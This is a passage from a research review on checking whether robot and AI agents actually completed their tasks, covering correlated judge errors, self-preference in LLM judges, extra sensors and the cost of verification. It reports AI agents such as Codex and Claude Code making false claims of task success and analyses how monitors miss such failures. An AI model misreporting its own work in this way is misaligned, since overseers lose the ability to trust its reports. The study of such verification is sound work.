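At least one judge more often makes the opposite mistake, rejecting successes. *OSCAR* (2026), which presents a model that generates video of how a robot's actions would turn out, uses GPT-5 to judge the results. On 100 real robot clips with human labels, half of them successes, GPT-5 accepted only 5 of the 50 failures but rejected 17 of the 50 successes. A judge this strict could help correct a planner that reports success too readily, but the robot would redo about a third of the tasks it had completed. The strictness may come from the prompt or the choice of frames rather than from the model.

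### When independent programmers make the same errors

Engineers faced a similar problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system follows the majority of their outputs. The method is only as reliable as promised if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), using 27 programs that students at two universities had written from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

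The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 tests before it was included in the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and the others were right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their failure rates if they had failed independently. On two of those cases, eight programs failed.

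Programmers with different teachers at different universities still made the same mistakes. In the early analysis, every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not with limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a straight line with the chosen vertex in the middle. They made these errors without copying each other, because some parts of the problem were easy to get wrong in the same way.

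Knight and Leveson concluded that using several versions may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it is useless. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, and their results support both points. They gave the original specification to AI coding agents built on 23 models and asked for programs in three languages. The 48 programs that passed the entry test failed together on 429 of a million cases, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

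Voting still helped a lot. A single program failed 387 times on average and a group of three failed 131 times, a reduction of about two-thirds, compared with less than a tenth for the three robot judges. Voting corrects a larger share of mistakes when the voters are nearly always right, as the programs were, than when they are wrong a quarter of the time, as the robot judges were.

A planner and a separately developed checker can make the same mistake when they both work from an ambiguous request. If a user asks a robot to put a cup "in the drawer" and there are two drawers, both models may assume the same wrong one. Asking the user which drawer they meant would help, but replacing the checker's model may not.

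### Are the best models also the most alike?

Language models can also make the same mistakes when they answer questions directly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same answer. This agreement is stronger between models that share characteristics and between more accurate models. A robot builder would naturally choose two of the best models available, and so might end up with two that make similar mistakes.

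In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone, even though at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of them. Shared mistakes explain only part of this gap, because weak models in the group would also have lowered the vote's accuracy.

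These measures don't apply directly to verdicts on a robot's task. Two models can choose different wrong answers to a multiple-choice question, but a yes-or-no verdict has only one wrong answer, so two wrong judges always agree. The important question is therefore whether they are wrong on the same attempts.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the size and direction of different models' errors on the same 568 forecasting questions. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Some of this correlation must come from the events themselves, since a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Similarly, a robot failure that no camera recorded would lead different models to make the same mistake when judging the task.

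Changing the judge can change which attempts are misjudged. *MobileGym* (2026), which tests agents that operate phone apps, had GPT-5.4 re-judge recordings that Qwen3.6-Plus had already judged. The total error rate was the same, but the errors were split differently between the two agents being tested.

### Letting every model judge every other

None of the judges in *FailBench* assessed its own actions, so the benchmark shows whether two outside judges make the same errors, but not whether an acting model and its checker do. To test that, researchers would need several models that each carry out tasks and then judge their own attempts and one another's.

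No published robot experiment seems to have this design. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 robot verifiers and finds that researchers validate them in three ways: comparing their verdicts with human labels, measuring how well a robot performs after training on those verdicts, and looking for behaviour that earns a high score without doing the task. None of these methods measures whether the verifier shares the acting model's errors.

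The closest study, *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), tested 37 language models on nine sets of text problems, including Sudoku, mathematics and science questions. The models also judged their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from models in other families. Each judge received the problem and the proposed answer, and reasoned in writing before giving a verdict.

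The main measure was verifier gain, the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. In the invented cup example from the start, 76 of the 90 accepted attempts succeeded, compared with 80 of all 100, so the gain would be about 4.4 percentage points.

Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking answers from other model families. More accurate models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and models in their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. This supports using a model from a different family as the checker, and suggests that the advantage could grow as models improve.

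But the comparison isn't quite like for like, because a strong model's remaining mistakes tend to be on hard problems, where any judge might struggle, whereas the answers it judges from other families include easy mistakes by weaker models. Lu and colleagues partly address this by measuring how similar the models' solutions were. Among pairs from different families, a judge was more likely to accept a wrong answer when its own solutions resembled those of the model it was judging. This is consistent with the two models reasoning in similar ways, but two strong models may also produce similar solutions just because both are usually right.

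Some models had also checked their work before being asked to. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the answers by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek models. The remaining errors had already passed one check by the same model, so a second check had fewer to catch. This may be less true of robot agents, because a fresh session of Codex's own model caught most of Codex's false claims in RUIBench.

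Checking also helped more with Sudoku and mathematics than with factual questions, where the judge needs much the same knowledge as the model that answered. The cup errand has elements of both. It is easier to tell whether a drawer is shut than to shut it, so the acting model may judge that well. Telling a cup from a sugar bowl takes the same skill before and after the robot moves, so a different model seems more likely to help there.

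### Does a model favour its own work?

A model that judges its own work may favour it because it is its own, as well as sharing the actor's blind spots. Researchers call this favouritism self-preference. It is hard to measure because a good model's answers may deserve the high scores it gives them. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores for its own answers with separate reference judgements of their quality. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) raises the same objection to counting how often a model prefers its own answers.

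The evidence that models favour their own work is mixed once researchers control for quality. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), judges favoured their own work even when marking it against specific criteria, and the bias was stronger for outputs they recognised as theirs. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) removed differences in writing style by having models select items rather than write. Self-preference was no longer significant after the study controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, but labels indicating whether the work was the judge's own did bias its judgments.

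In *APEX-Agents* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash graded several agents on office tasks, including one that ran on Gemini 3 Flash itself. It wrongly passed that agent on 1 of 84 criteria (1.2%), about the same as its overall rate of 1.3%. It judged the finished work against a rubric, without access to the steps the agent took.

If models favour their own work because they recognize it, a robot's final camera images should cause little self-preference, since a cup on a table looks the same whichever model put it there. The planner's notes are easier to recognize because they are in the model's own words and often labelled as its own. Starting a fresh session without those notes may therefore remove most of the self-preference.

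RUIBench already has half of the data needed to separate these effects. GPT-6 Astra caught a larger share of the false claims from Codex, which runs on the same model, than of those from Claude Code. Self-preference would produce the opposite result, but Codex's failures may have been easier to see. The other half of the data would come from having Claude Opus 5.5 judge the same images from both agents. If it also caught a larger share of Codex's false claims, by a similar margin, Codex's failures were probably easier to see. If each model instead did relatively worse on its own agent's claims, that would be direct evidence that an actor and its judge share mistakes because they are the same model.

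## What a second camera or another kind of sensor adds

Suppose a robot has to push a network plug into a socket. The plug stops about a millimetre short, so its latch hasn't clicked, and the cable will come loose when someone moves it. The plug looks fully inserted in the overhead camera's image, so the acting model judges the attempt successful. A second model given the same image will probably make the same mistake, even if its training was very different.

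This puts a lower limit on the errors of any judge that works only from such pictures. Say that a share *q* of failed attempts produce images that look just like those of successful ones. The judge has no basis for telling these failures from successes, so it must accept both at the same rate. If it rejects a share *a* of successes and misses a share *m* of failures, then

*m* ≥ *q*(1 − *a*).

If 30% of failures look like successes and the judge rejects 5% of successes, it misses at least 28.5% of failures. A vote among ten models has the same limit, because the vote is itself a judge working from the same images. To lower the limit without rejecting more successes, the designer has to reduce *q*, the share of failures that look like successes, which takes a camera in another place or a different kind of sensor.

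### What each sensor could tell us about the plug

| Sensor | What it could reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Overhead camera | The plug is upright and in the right socket | The missing millimetre lies along the line of sight, so it hardly changes the picture |
| Wrist camera | A gap between the plug and the rim of the socket | The gripper may cover the gap, and a close-up may not show which socket it is |
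| Force sensor in the wrist | Resistance, then a sudden change as the latch gives way | A plug that jams against the rim also resists |
| Microphone | The click | Motor noise may drown it out, or something else may click |

Real recordings show how hard the force signal is to interpret. In *REASSEMBLE*, Sliwowski, Jadav and colleagues (2025) had people steer a robot arm to assemble and take apart pegs, gears and electrical connectors on a standard task board. Their dataset contains 4,551 attempts, of which 4,035 succeeded. They recorded each attempt with two outside cameras, a wrist camera, three microphones, a wrist sensor for force and torque (twisting force), and an event camera, which registers changes in brightness at each pixel instead of taking whole frames.

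For a waterproof connector, the downward force was averaged over all the insertions. The arm moves freely for the first 20% of the motion, then touches the socket and searches for the right alignment until about 75%. The force drops briefly when the plug lines up with the socket, and the gripper then keeps pushing until the connector snaps into place. The drop is a sign of alignment, so a judge that mistook it for the click would accept a plug that was lined up but not fully inserted.

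A robot can also produce evidence by acting, for example by pulling gently on the plug. A latched plug should hold and a loose one should slide out, and the force readings for these two outcomes are easier to tell apart than those for a latch and a jam. The people who steered the arm in *REASSEMBLE* got similar evidence from their hand controller, which passed back a scaled-down version of the forces on the gripper. This gave them cues about whether a peg had lined up with its hole.

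### One view or several

Google DeepMind has promoted its planners' ability to make judgements using several cameras. In an example from *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, a robot must move a pack of biscuits from a basket to a shelf, next to a blue bowl, and no single camera provides enough information. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, April 2026) presented a newer planner as better at combining camera streams. In its example, the planner uses several views to decide when a blue pen is in a black pen holder.

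In Graesser and Xu's chart, ER 1.6 detects success better than both ER 1.5 and the general-purpose Gemini 3.0 Flash, from one view and from several. This is evidence that a newer model judges better with the same cameras. But the single-view and multi-view tests contain different examples, and Graesser and Xu warn that the scores aren't comparable, so the results don't measure how much one model gains from an extra camera.

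Pacaud and colleagues varied how many camera views they gave Guardian, their separate failure detector, and how they presented the images to it. They then measured how often it correctly judged the execution of a subtask.

| Images before and after the subtask | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One view, joined into a single picture | 0.69 |
| One view, as separate images | 0.72 |
| Several views, joined into a single picture | 0.74 |
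| Several views, as separate images | 0.83 |

The extra views raised accuracy by 11 points when the images were separate, but by only 5 points when they were combined into one picture. Pacaud and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to clutter. A designer who adds a camera may therefore lose half the benefit by putting its image in a grid with the others.

The 11-point gain is an imperfect measure of what the extra views contributed. Guardian's accuracy at judging plans also rose in the same comparison, from 0.82 to 0.84, even though every plan comes with only one front image, so something other than the views probably had a small effect. But two of the five test sets, RoboFail and RoboVQA, have only a single view, so the gain may well be larger on the sets with several.

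Pacaud and colleagues don't report whether the extra views reduced missed failures or false alarms, but their other figures give a rough range. The final Guardian accepts 91% of successful executions and catches 76% of failed ones. The single-view version's average accuracy of 0.72 fits very different error rates. If it was worse only because it missed more failures, it would have caught about 53% of them. If it was worse only because of false alarms, it would have rejected about 32% of successes instead of 9%.

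The plug example is the kind of failure that Guardian catches least often, even with several views. Guardian catches 61% of failures in which the robot handles the right object and completes the motion but leaves the object in the wrong position or state. It catches 96% of failures in which nothing changed and 89% of those in which the gripper missed its target.

Another camera may not solve this problem, because Guardian often makes mistakes about the images it already has. Pacaud and colleagues had a person compare Guardian's written reasoning with the images for 300 attempts. In 68% to 93% of its wrong verdicts, depending on the test set, Guardian's first mistake was in describing the images rather than in reasoning from a correct description. Some of the details it got wrong may have been out of sight, but others must have been visible.

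*ROVER (2025)*, which presents a method for following robot tasks on video, compares how well the same methods work when only the camera position changes. The video came from a camera on the wrist, a fixed camera on the left, or a fixed camera on the right. All the methods did best with the wrist camera, both at estimating progress and at describing single frames, probably because the object or the gripper is sometimes out of the fixed cameras' view.

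*ROVER* measures how closely estimated progress follows true progress, so its results can't separate missed failures from false alarms either. An estimate that is wrong about the plug's last millimetre could also still score well, because that millimetre is a tiny part of the whole motion.

More frames from the same camera can also provide new evidence. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2, the successor to ER 1.6, detects success and failure from raw video instead of snapshots, to catch problems that occur partway through a task, such as spills. Video might show the plug springing back as the gripper lets go. In one *REASSEMBLE* recording, a peg sticks after insertion, and the event camera clearly registers its movement when the robot nudges it loose.

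### What force readings add to a diagnosis

Force sensors can reveal much more than cameras about why a robot failed. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) simulated an arm that picks up and places objects, and made it fail for known reasons. In one set of 2,000 failures, the object slipped out of the gripper because the grip was too weak, the object was too heavy or its surface was too slippery. A small classifier that received force and gripper readings identified the correct cause in 98.6% of cases. The best classifier using camera images was correct in 54.5%, compared with 34.7% for always guessing the most common cause.

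When the robot couldn't find the object, however, a classifier identified the cause from two images in 91.0% of cases, since an empty table or dim light is easy to see.

Part of this contrast comes from how Pathak and Krishna built the test, as they acknowledge. The simulator's images don't show weight, friction or grip strength, whereas a real camera might show an arm sagging under a heavy load. The test also includes only failed attempts, and the task is to identify why each one failed. A camera may be useless for explaining why a cup slipped but still show that the cup is on the floor. With the plug, however, the outcome itself is hard to see, and the cause hardly matters.

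Pathak and Krishna then gave six open vision-language models the force data as ten lines of text. The counts below are calculated from their published scores on 35 failed grasps. Always choosing the most common cause of failure would give 14 correct answers.

| Model | Images | Force text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 11 | 10 | 18 |
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 11 | 16 | 17 |
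| InternVL3-8B | 11 | 18 | 16 |
| Pixtral-12B | 12 | 17 | 16 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 11 | 19 | 11 |

No model beat the simple guess when using images alone, but four did with the force text. With only 35 cases, differences of one or two are not meaningful, though a change from 11 to 19 is harder to attribute to chance. Even the best result is far below the 98.6% that a small trained classifier reached from the force data. The short text loses some detail, and general-purpose models may have little experience of reading force measurements. A designer who adds a force sensor may therefore also need to train a judge to use it.

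*ProTracer (2026)* describes a system that is closer to judging outcomes. It uses sudden changes in the arm and gripper readings to choose which video frames a vision-language model should inspect. Failure detection was still 98.24% without those readings, so they added at most two points. They mattered much more for timing. Without them, the share of failures the system located to within half a second fell from 71.18% to 30.79%, and the share it classified correctly by type fell from 72.91% to 57.39%. Without video, it named the right type in only 15.02% of cases. The percentages are consistent with 406 failed attempts.

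Video alone did so well that most of those failures must have been fairly easy to see. A force sensor can help more with a failure like an unlatched plug, which is harder to see. In *FailBench*, judges given only images scored close to chance on assembly tasks of this kind.

Sliwowski and colleagues also trained a monitor on their own recordings, and it reached 96% accuracy using only the wrist camera. Its task was easier than the one that produced the near-chance scores. It was trained on frames near the start of each action, labelled as ready to begin, and frames from the last 5%, labelled as complete. A model can do well at this by telling an empty gripper from a full one, and may never have to tell a seated plug from one that stopped a millimetre short.

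The same recordings could support a much more direct test. They include 516 failures, and insertion is the action that fails most often. Researchers could train one judge on the images alone and another on the images and force readings, then compare how many failed insertions each misses. They would have to use balanced accuracy, because 89% of the attempts succeeded.

### Listening for the click

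Roboticists have recorded sound for this purpose for some years. *REASSEMBLE* lists an earlier dataset, from research on detecting failures published in 2021, that contains 229 scripted attempts by a two-armed Baxter robot, recorded with one microphone and one camera that also measures depth. In *REFLECT* (2023), Liu, Bahety and Song turned a robot's observations, including sound, into a written summary. A language model then used the summary to explain what had gone wrong, which is again a different task from noticing a failure. The summary made sound usable by a model that can read only text, and Pathak and Krishna later did much the same with force.

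More recent work gives a model sound along with other sensor data. *M2R2 (2025)* divides long *REASSEMBLE* recordings into actions such as "insert USB", using the cameras, the gripper's microphone, the force sensor and the gripper's position. Sliwowski and colleagues report that early results from this combination improved on vision alone. We can't tell how much of the improvement came from sound, and a model can recognise an attempt to insert a plug without judging whether the plug is in. Google DeepMind lists audio among ER 2's inputs, but that doesn't show whether audio improves its verdicts.

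The operators who recorded *REASSEMBLE* described each action aloud as they worked and pressed a key to mark its start and end. If the room microphones picked this up, a judge trained on the sound could learn to rely on a voice or a keystroke that won't be there when the robot works alone. A fair test of sound would remove the speech, or compare successful and failed insertions with the same narration.

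### When another sensor makes the verdict worse

In the plug example, the obvious rule is to accept an attempt only if every sensor indicates success, but this makes false alarms more frequent, as it does when two judges must both accept. If four sensors each wrongly reject 5% of successes independently, together they would reject about 18.5% of properly seated plugs.

Letting a model weigh all the evidence together avoids the rigid rule, but the model may weigh it badly. Llama's score on failed grasps fell from 19 to 11 when images were added to the force text, although memory limits meant that it received four images while the other models received eight. *CoTacWAM (2026)* reports a smaller drop for a robot model that combines vision and touch. With touch pads on both sides of the gripper, the model recognised contact in 99.91% of cases and the strength of the contact in 93.25%. Adding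 input from the wrist lowered these figures to 99.06% and 91.37%.

Moving a camera can matter as much as adding one. In Pathak and Krishna's third set of failures, the robot couldn't put an object into a container because the container was closed, full or out of reach. A classifier correctly identified the cause from images in 99.8% of cases, but in only 60.5% when the images came from new camera angles. It had learned where the container usually appeared in the images. A judge trained with one camera over one workbench could fail in the same way if someone bumps the tripod.

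A wrist camera can also leave out the surroundings, so it might show a perfectly seated plug without showing that it is in the wrong socket. Missing the surroundings can also make it harder for the model to act. *Assessing the Marginal Utility of Exocentric Head Views (2026)* compares robots whose wrist cameras have a wide or a narrower field of view. The robots with the narrower view needed 11% to 20% more control steps on each of three tasks. The paper's explanation is that performance depends on how much of the relevant scene the images contain, not on how many cameras there are.

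Force sensors need calibration because the reading at the wrist includes a constant offset from the sensor itself and the weight of the gripper, which pulls in a different direction relative to the sensor when the hand tilts. Sliwowski and colleagues held the arm in six orientations to estimate the gripper's mass, its centre of mass and the offset, then corrected for them. If the offset later drifts, the reading can show a force from a plug the robot isn't touching. A judge that treats the force reading as more objective than the camera image may then rely on the less accurate of the two.

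Even an accurate force reading may not show whether a task succeeded. *CoTacWAM* points out that a plug can meet strong resistance both when it seats properly and when it hits the panel around the socket. Its detector therefore uses a small neural network that takes earlier readings into account instead of reacting to a single peak. The network tracks the forces on both sides of the gripper and the motion of the arm. Strong resistance is normal while the plug is still moving down, but suggests a jam if the plug isn't moving. At each moment, the network produces a score that estimates whether the attempt is failing, and the system confirms a failure only if the score stays above a task-specific threshold for a sustained interval.

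For our plug, the movement may also stop because the plug has reached the bottom. Telling these apart requires knowing how deep the plug should go. A designer could instead have the computer at the other end report whether it has a network connection. But the metal contacts might touch before the latch catches, so the computer could report a connection while the cable is still loose. No sensor can settle whether the task is complete unless the instruction makes clear whether the user wants a network connection or a latched cable.

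### More evidence for the actor or for the checker?

Most experiments with extra sensors give them to the acting model and measure how often it succeeds. *FAVLA (2026)*, for example, describes a VLA that uses force readings. With vision only, it succeeded in 63.3% of attempts at assembling gears and 50.0% at flipping a box. The complete design reached 90.0% and 95.0%, but it also changed how the model predicts and refines its motions, so the improvement can't be attributed to the sensor alone.

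*Seeing Through the Displaced Frame (2026)* isolates the sensor's effect better, because its researchers retrained the policy each time they removed an input. They also added errors to the target position given to the robot. With the largest errors, the robot inserted a peg in 96.6% of attempts with every input, 78.1% without force and 30.7% without vision. Removing force lowered success by at most one point on gears and by 5 to 8 points on nuts, so force helped most in the task with the tightest fit. But the peg results without force varied by 10 to 15 points between training runs.

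Experiments with cameras give similar results. In *TAVIS (2026)*, which tests simulated humanoid robots that can move their heads, removing the wrist cameras cut average success from 47.1% to 27.5% when the robot had a head camera, and from 38.8% to 22.5% when it had a fixed camera. On one task, however, a different kind of policy did as well without the wrist cameras as long as it had the head camera.

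With the same judge, a robot that fails less often also makes fewer false claims of success, though none of these numbers measures how accurate the verdicts are. If the judge accepts every success and 70% of failures, about 16% of completion claims would be false with the peg policy that lacks force input, and about 2% with the policy that has every input. A designer with only one force sensor could reasonably give it to the acting model for this reason alone.

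The drawback is that the remaining failures are ones the sensor didn't prevent. If the robot pushes until the force reading suggests that the plug is fully inserted, its remaining failures will include jams that gave a similar reading. A checker that relies on that reading is likely to accept them. A microphone would give the checker evidence that hadn't already misled the actor. So would the force sensor if the robot gently pulled on the plug after inserting it, because the pull creates a new reading.

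There is little direct evidence about what happens when only the checker gets the extra sensor. Pathak and Krishna come close, because a fixed script moved the arm and separate models received the force data, but they asked those models for a cause, not whether the task succeeded. Guardian's extra views went to a separate judge, but Pacaud and colleagues didn't test whether the acting system had the same information. Other detectors don't yet use force data. The one Qi, Wang and colleagues present in *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* works from video, and they name force and joint readings as future work.

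A suitable experiment would have a robot insert plugs using only its cameras, while researchers record force, sound and extra camera views that the robot never receives. A person would then tug each plug to check whether it was properly inserted. The same judge would assess every attempt from the robot's own images alone, and again with each of the other recordings added. The researchers would also need to repeat the trial with a robot that uses force readings while inserting the plug, to see whether those readings still help the judge when the robot has them too. If they help the judge catch far fewer of the remaining failures, that would be a good reason to reserve some evidence for the judge.

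## What separate checking costs in time, computing and hardware

A robot with a separate judge may have to wait for a verdict, and each verdict uses computing. Extra cameras and sensors need mounting, calibration and repair, and a sensor reserved for the judge is unavailable to the acting model. False alarms also waste time on needless retries. How much each of these matters depends on when the check happens and what the robot does with the verdict.

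### How long the robot can wait

Suppose the cup has landed next to the drawer and the robot has stopped moving. The cup will still be there in half a minute, so a verdict that takes that long only delays the robot. But if the cup is sliding out of the gripper at 1 cm a second and the fingers hold 4 cm of it, the robot has about four seconds to tighten its grip. Once the cup is loose, it falls 20 cm in about a fifth of a second.

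Large models often take more than four seconds to answer. In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o took 14.0 seconds on average to answer a question about video of a robot at work. RUIBench's simulator allows 8 seconds per reply, a figure based on more recent models. Either delay is tolerable after the robot has put a cup down, but too long to save a cup that is slipping. Even at the end of a task, waiting can do harm, for example if the robot has left a tap running.

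A monitor can also gain time by predicting risk. The one in *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) estimates the risk in the current image and predicts the risk that would follow from the robot's proposed motion, so it can give a warning before the robot moves.

### A small checker and two large ones

*Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of checking times. Its checker, HDH, judges motions before the robot carries them out. The VLA proposes two short motions, HDH estimates how likely each is to lead to success, and the robot carries out the first eight steps of the one with the higher estimate. The researchers also had GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra choose between two motions in the same way.

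The timings should apply fairly well to judging outcomes, because a model that judges the result of a task also has to process a few images and return a short answer. The accuracy may not apply at all, because choosing the better of two motions is a different problem from telling whether the cup is in the drawer.

The table gives the median time per decision in simulation, including the VLA's own computing time. The last column multiplies that time by 65, the number of decisions in an attempt that uses all 520 steps allowed.

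| Checker | Time per decision | Time for a full-length attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 s | 44 s |
| HDH | 0.72 s | 47 s |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.4 s | 8 min |
| GPT-5 | 27.7 s | 30 min |

HDH has 845,000 parameters, so it adds very little computation, even though its image features need an extra pass through part of the VLA. Choosing at random between two motions took 0.69 seconds, and scoring them with HDH added less than 0.03 seconds. These times include running the simulator. For the two large models, they also include waiting for the network and the service, so a large model on a local machine could answer at a different speed.

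HDH raised average success on four simulated tasks from 78.8% to 82.3%. Neither of the slower large models did better, although Hsieh and colleagues tested GPT-5 on only 60 episodes. On a real arm, HDH raised success from 67 of 150 attempts to 101, but they compared it only with the unchecked VLA.

HDH needs few resources to run, but each task requires its own version, trained on the VLA's successes and failures. In simulation, that took 100 attempts per task. For the real arm, the researchers kept 150 attempts of up to 40 seconds each, or as much as 100 minutes of motion, and an operator had to label every outcome. That effort could easily be worthwhile for a factory robot that repeats one task all day, but not for a household robot that gets a new request every hour. A large vision-language model needs no such training, so it may take fewer resources overall for tasks that the robot does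 only a few times.

### Fees and computing

Bai and colleagues report what their agents cost to run in RUIBench, which gives a rough price for one more reply. Codex cost an average of $1.66 per episode and typically made 23 replies, or about 7 cents per reply. Claude Code cost about 5 cents per reply. A single check at the end by a judge in a fresh context would probably cost less, because the judge has no long history to process. A three-model vote would roughly triple the cost of the check.

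Checking every one of the 65 decisions, at 7 cents each, would cost about $4.50, nearly three times as much as the whole Codex episode. HDH would add about 2.4 seconds of computing over the same 65 decisions, which would cost about a fifth of a cent at the $2.68 an hour that Bai and colleagues give for renting a high-end graphics processor.

Some designers therefore avoid using a large model during execution. *RAFAIL* (2026) describes a failure detector that works without one, because running a vision-language model continuously alongside the policy requires a lot of extra computing.

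### Checking plans on a real arm

Eze and Crick (2026), in *Verify2Act*, measured the resources used by a more elaborate check over whole episodes. GPT-4o proposes three plans for moving coloured blocks with a cheap robot arm. A world model predicts how each action in every plan would change the scene, and a critic scores whether the predicted scenes are plausible and reach the goal. If no plan passes, GPT-4o tries again.

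| | GPT-4o alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Time per planning call | 3.4 s | 24.0 s |
| Time per episode | 81 s | 109 s |
| Successful episodes | 32 of 60 | 50 of 60 |

One way to weigh the delay against the higher success rate is to divide the time per episode by the success rate. If the robot starts again after each failure, the average time to a success is 152 seconds without the check and 131 seconds with it. On these figures, the check saves time overall, even though it makes each episode longer.

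But the check can't easily explain all of that improvement. It judges plans, and only four of the 28 failures without it came from a wrong plan. In the other 24, the plan was right but the arm failed to grasp or place an object properly. With the check, there were ten such failures, even though both systems used the same movement skills. The critic may have selected plans that were easier to carry out, or the difference may have been due to chance. If the check had fixed only the four wrong plans, success would have been 60% and the average time to a success would have risen to 182 seconds.

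A fast component doesn't guarantee a fast check. In a simulated test, the world model took 0.08 seconds to work through a plan, compared with 5.1 seconds for a model that generates full images. On the real arm, however, a planning call took 24 seconds with the fast model and 30 seconds with an image-generating one. Most of that time must have gone to other steps, such as fitting a simulated scene to the camera image, which took several seconds.

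A poor critic adds further delay by rejecting good plans. When Eze and Crick substituted a weaker world model, 38% of the plans the robot carried out had not passed the check and were used only because the robot had run out of tries. These plans succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 59% for the plans that passed, so the rejections seem to have been uninformative. The average episode took 126 seconds, longer than with either system in the table.

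### Cameras, sensors and their upkeep

A checker doesn't always need new hardware. The monitor in *RC-NF* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses one of the two cameras the robot's VLA already needs, and runs on a consumer graphics card. However, a misleading image from the shared camera can cause both the actor and the checker to make mistakes.

Where a new sensor is necessary, its purchase price may matter less than its upkeep. If a sensor costs *P*, lasts for *n* episodes and needs maintenance costing *M* every *k* episodes, then

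hardware cost per episode = *P*/*n* + *M*/*k*.

In an example with invented figures, a $1,000 camera that lasts 50,000 episodes costs 2 cents per episode. Recalibrating it every 1,000 episodes adds 6 cents if the work takes a technician an hour at $60 an hour. A soft tactile fingertip that costs $300 and wears out after 2,000 episodes would cost 15 cents per episode before any calibration. On a robot that runs only a few times a day, the equipment may become obsolete long before it wears out, so *n* is much smaller and the purchase price makes up most of the cost per episode.

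Neglecting calibration can make the checker worse. On the real arm in RUIBench, the two cameras' position estimates for the same object sometimes differed by up to 1.5 cm. If a task allows only 1 cm of error, a checker that relies on the second camera could reject a good placement or accept a bad one. Force sensors also need careful calibration.

### Calling the larger model near the end of a step

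The simplest way to reduce these demands is to check less often. If GPT-6 Astra checks only twice, once after the robot tries to put the cup in the drawer and once after it shuts the drawer, the robot waits for two answers instead of 65. The robot can't respond in time to save a slipping cup, but the first check can detect a missing cup before the drawer is closed.

The robot then needs a signal that a step is nearly over. *CycleVLA* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains the VLA itself to output two extra numbers with each motion, one for stopping and one for progress through the current step. When predicted progress reaches 0.9, the system sends GPT-5.2 the views from a fixed camera and a wrist camera, along with the current step and the full list of steps. GPT-5.2 then decides whether the robot should go on or return to an earlier step, such as the grasp if the cup has dropped.

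The robot goes back by playing its recorded motions in reverse. It then samples eight possible motions from the VLA and carries out the one closest to the others, on the assumption that good motions tend to resemble each other.

The table shows where the time went in an average simulated episode on two graphics processors.

| | A10 (slower) | A100 (faster) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary motion and VLA computing | 147.6 s | 44.7 s |
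| Waiting for GPT-5.2 | 12.9 s | 15.3 s |
| Going back and sampling new motions | 54.8 s | 16.9 s |
| Total | 215.3 s | 76.9 s |

On the slower processor, responding to the verdicts took four times as long as getting them. On the faster one, waiting for GPT-5.2 took up 20% of the total time, up from 6%, because everything except the remote model sped up. As robots get faster onboard computers, remote checks may make up a larger share of the delay.

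Ma and colleagues also tested how often GPT-5.2 raised false alarms. The VLA succeeded in 89.3% of episodes without any correction. When the researchers ended an episode as soon as GPT-5.2 predicted a failure, and counted it as failed, success fell to 79.7%. Stopping an episode that was going to fail anyway doesn't change the success rate, so GPT-5.2 must have stopped about 11% of the episodes that would have succeeded. Ma and colleagues suggest that a model asked to predict failure tends to confirm that there is one.

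Yet when the robot responded to the predictions by going back and trying again, its success rate rose to 95.3%. A false alarm only wasted some time, because the robot could undo its last few motions. That was possible in simulation, the only setting tested, but a real robot can't undo some mistakes, such as spilling coffee, by reversing its arm.

The check mainly saved computing. When the researchers left GPT-5.2 out and sampled eight motions at the start and at every transition between steps, success was slightly higher, at 96.9%, but an episode took 464 seconds on the slower processor. With GPT-5.2's verdict, they could limit this sampling to steps that seemed to need it.

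This design also depends on the acting model's judgement of its own progress. If the VLA gets stuck and its predicted progress never reaches 0.9, the system never calls the larger model. A time limit on each step would guard against this with little extra computation.

### A fast monitor beside a slow one

Agia and colleagues introduced another design, Sentinel, in 2024. It runs two monitors at once and uses each to detect the kinds of failure that suit its speed.

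The fast monitor looks for erratic motion by comparing the overlapping parts of successive plans, as does the lightweight detector that Seligmann and colleagues later built for VLAs. At each new plan, the monitor samples many possible motions, measures how far their distribution has shifted since the previous plan, and adds the shift to a running total. It raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold set from successful runs.

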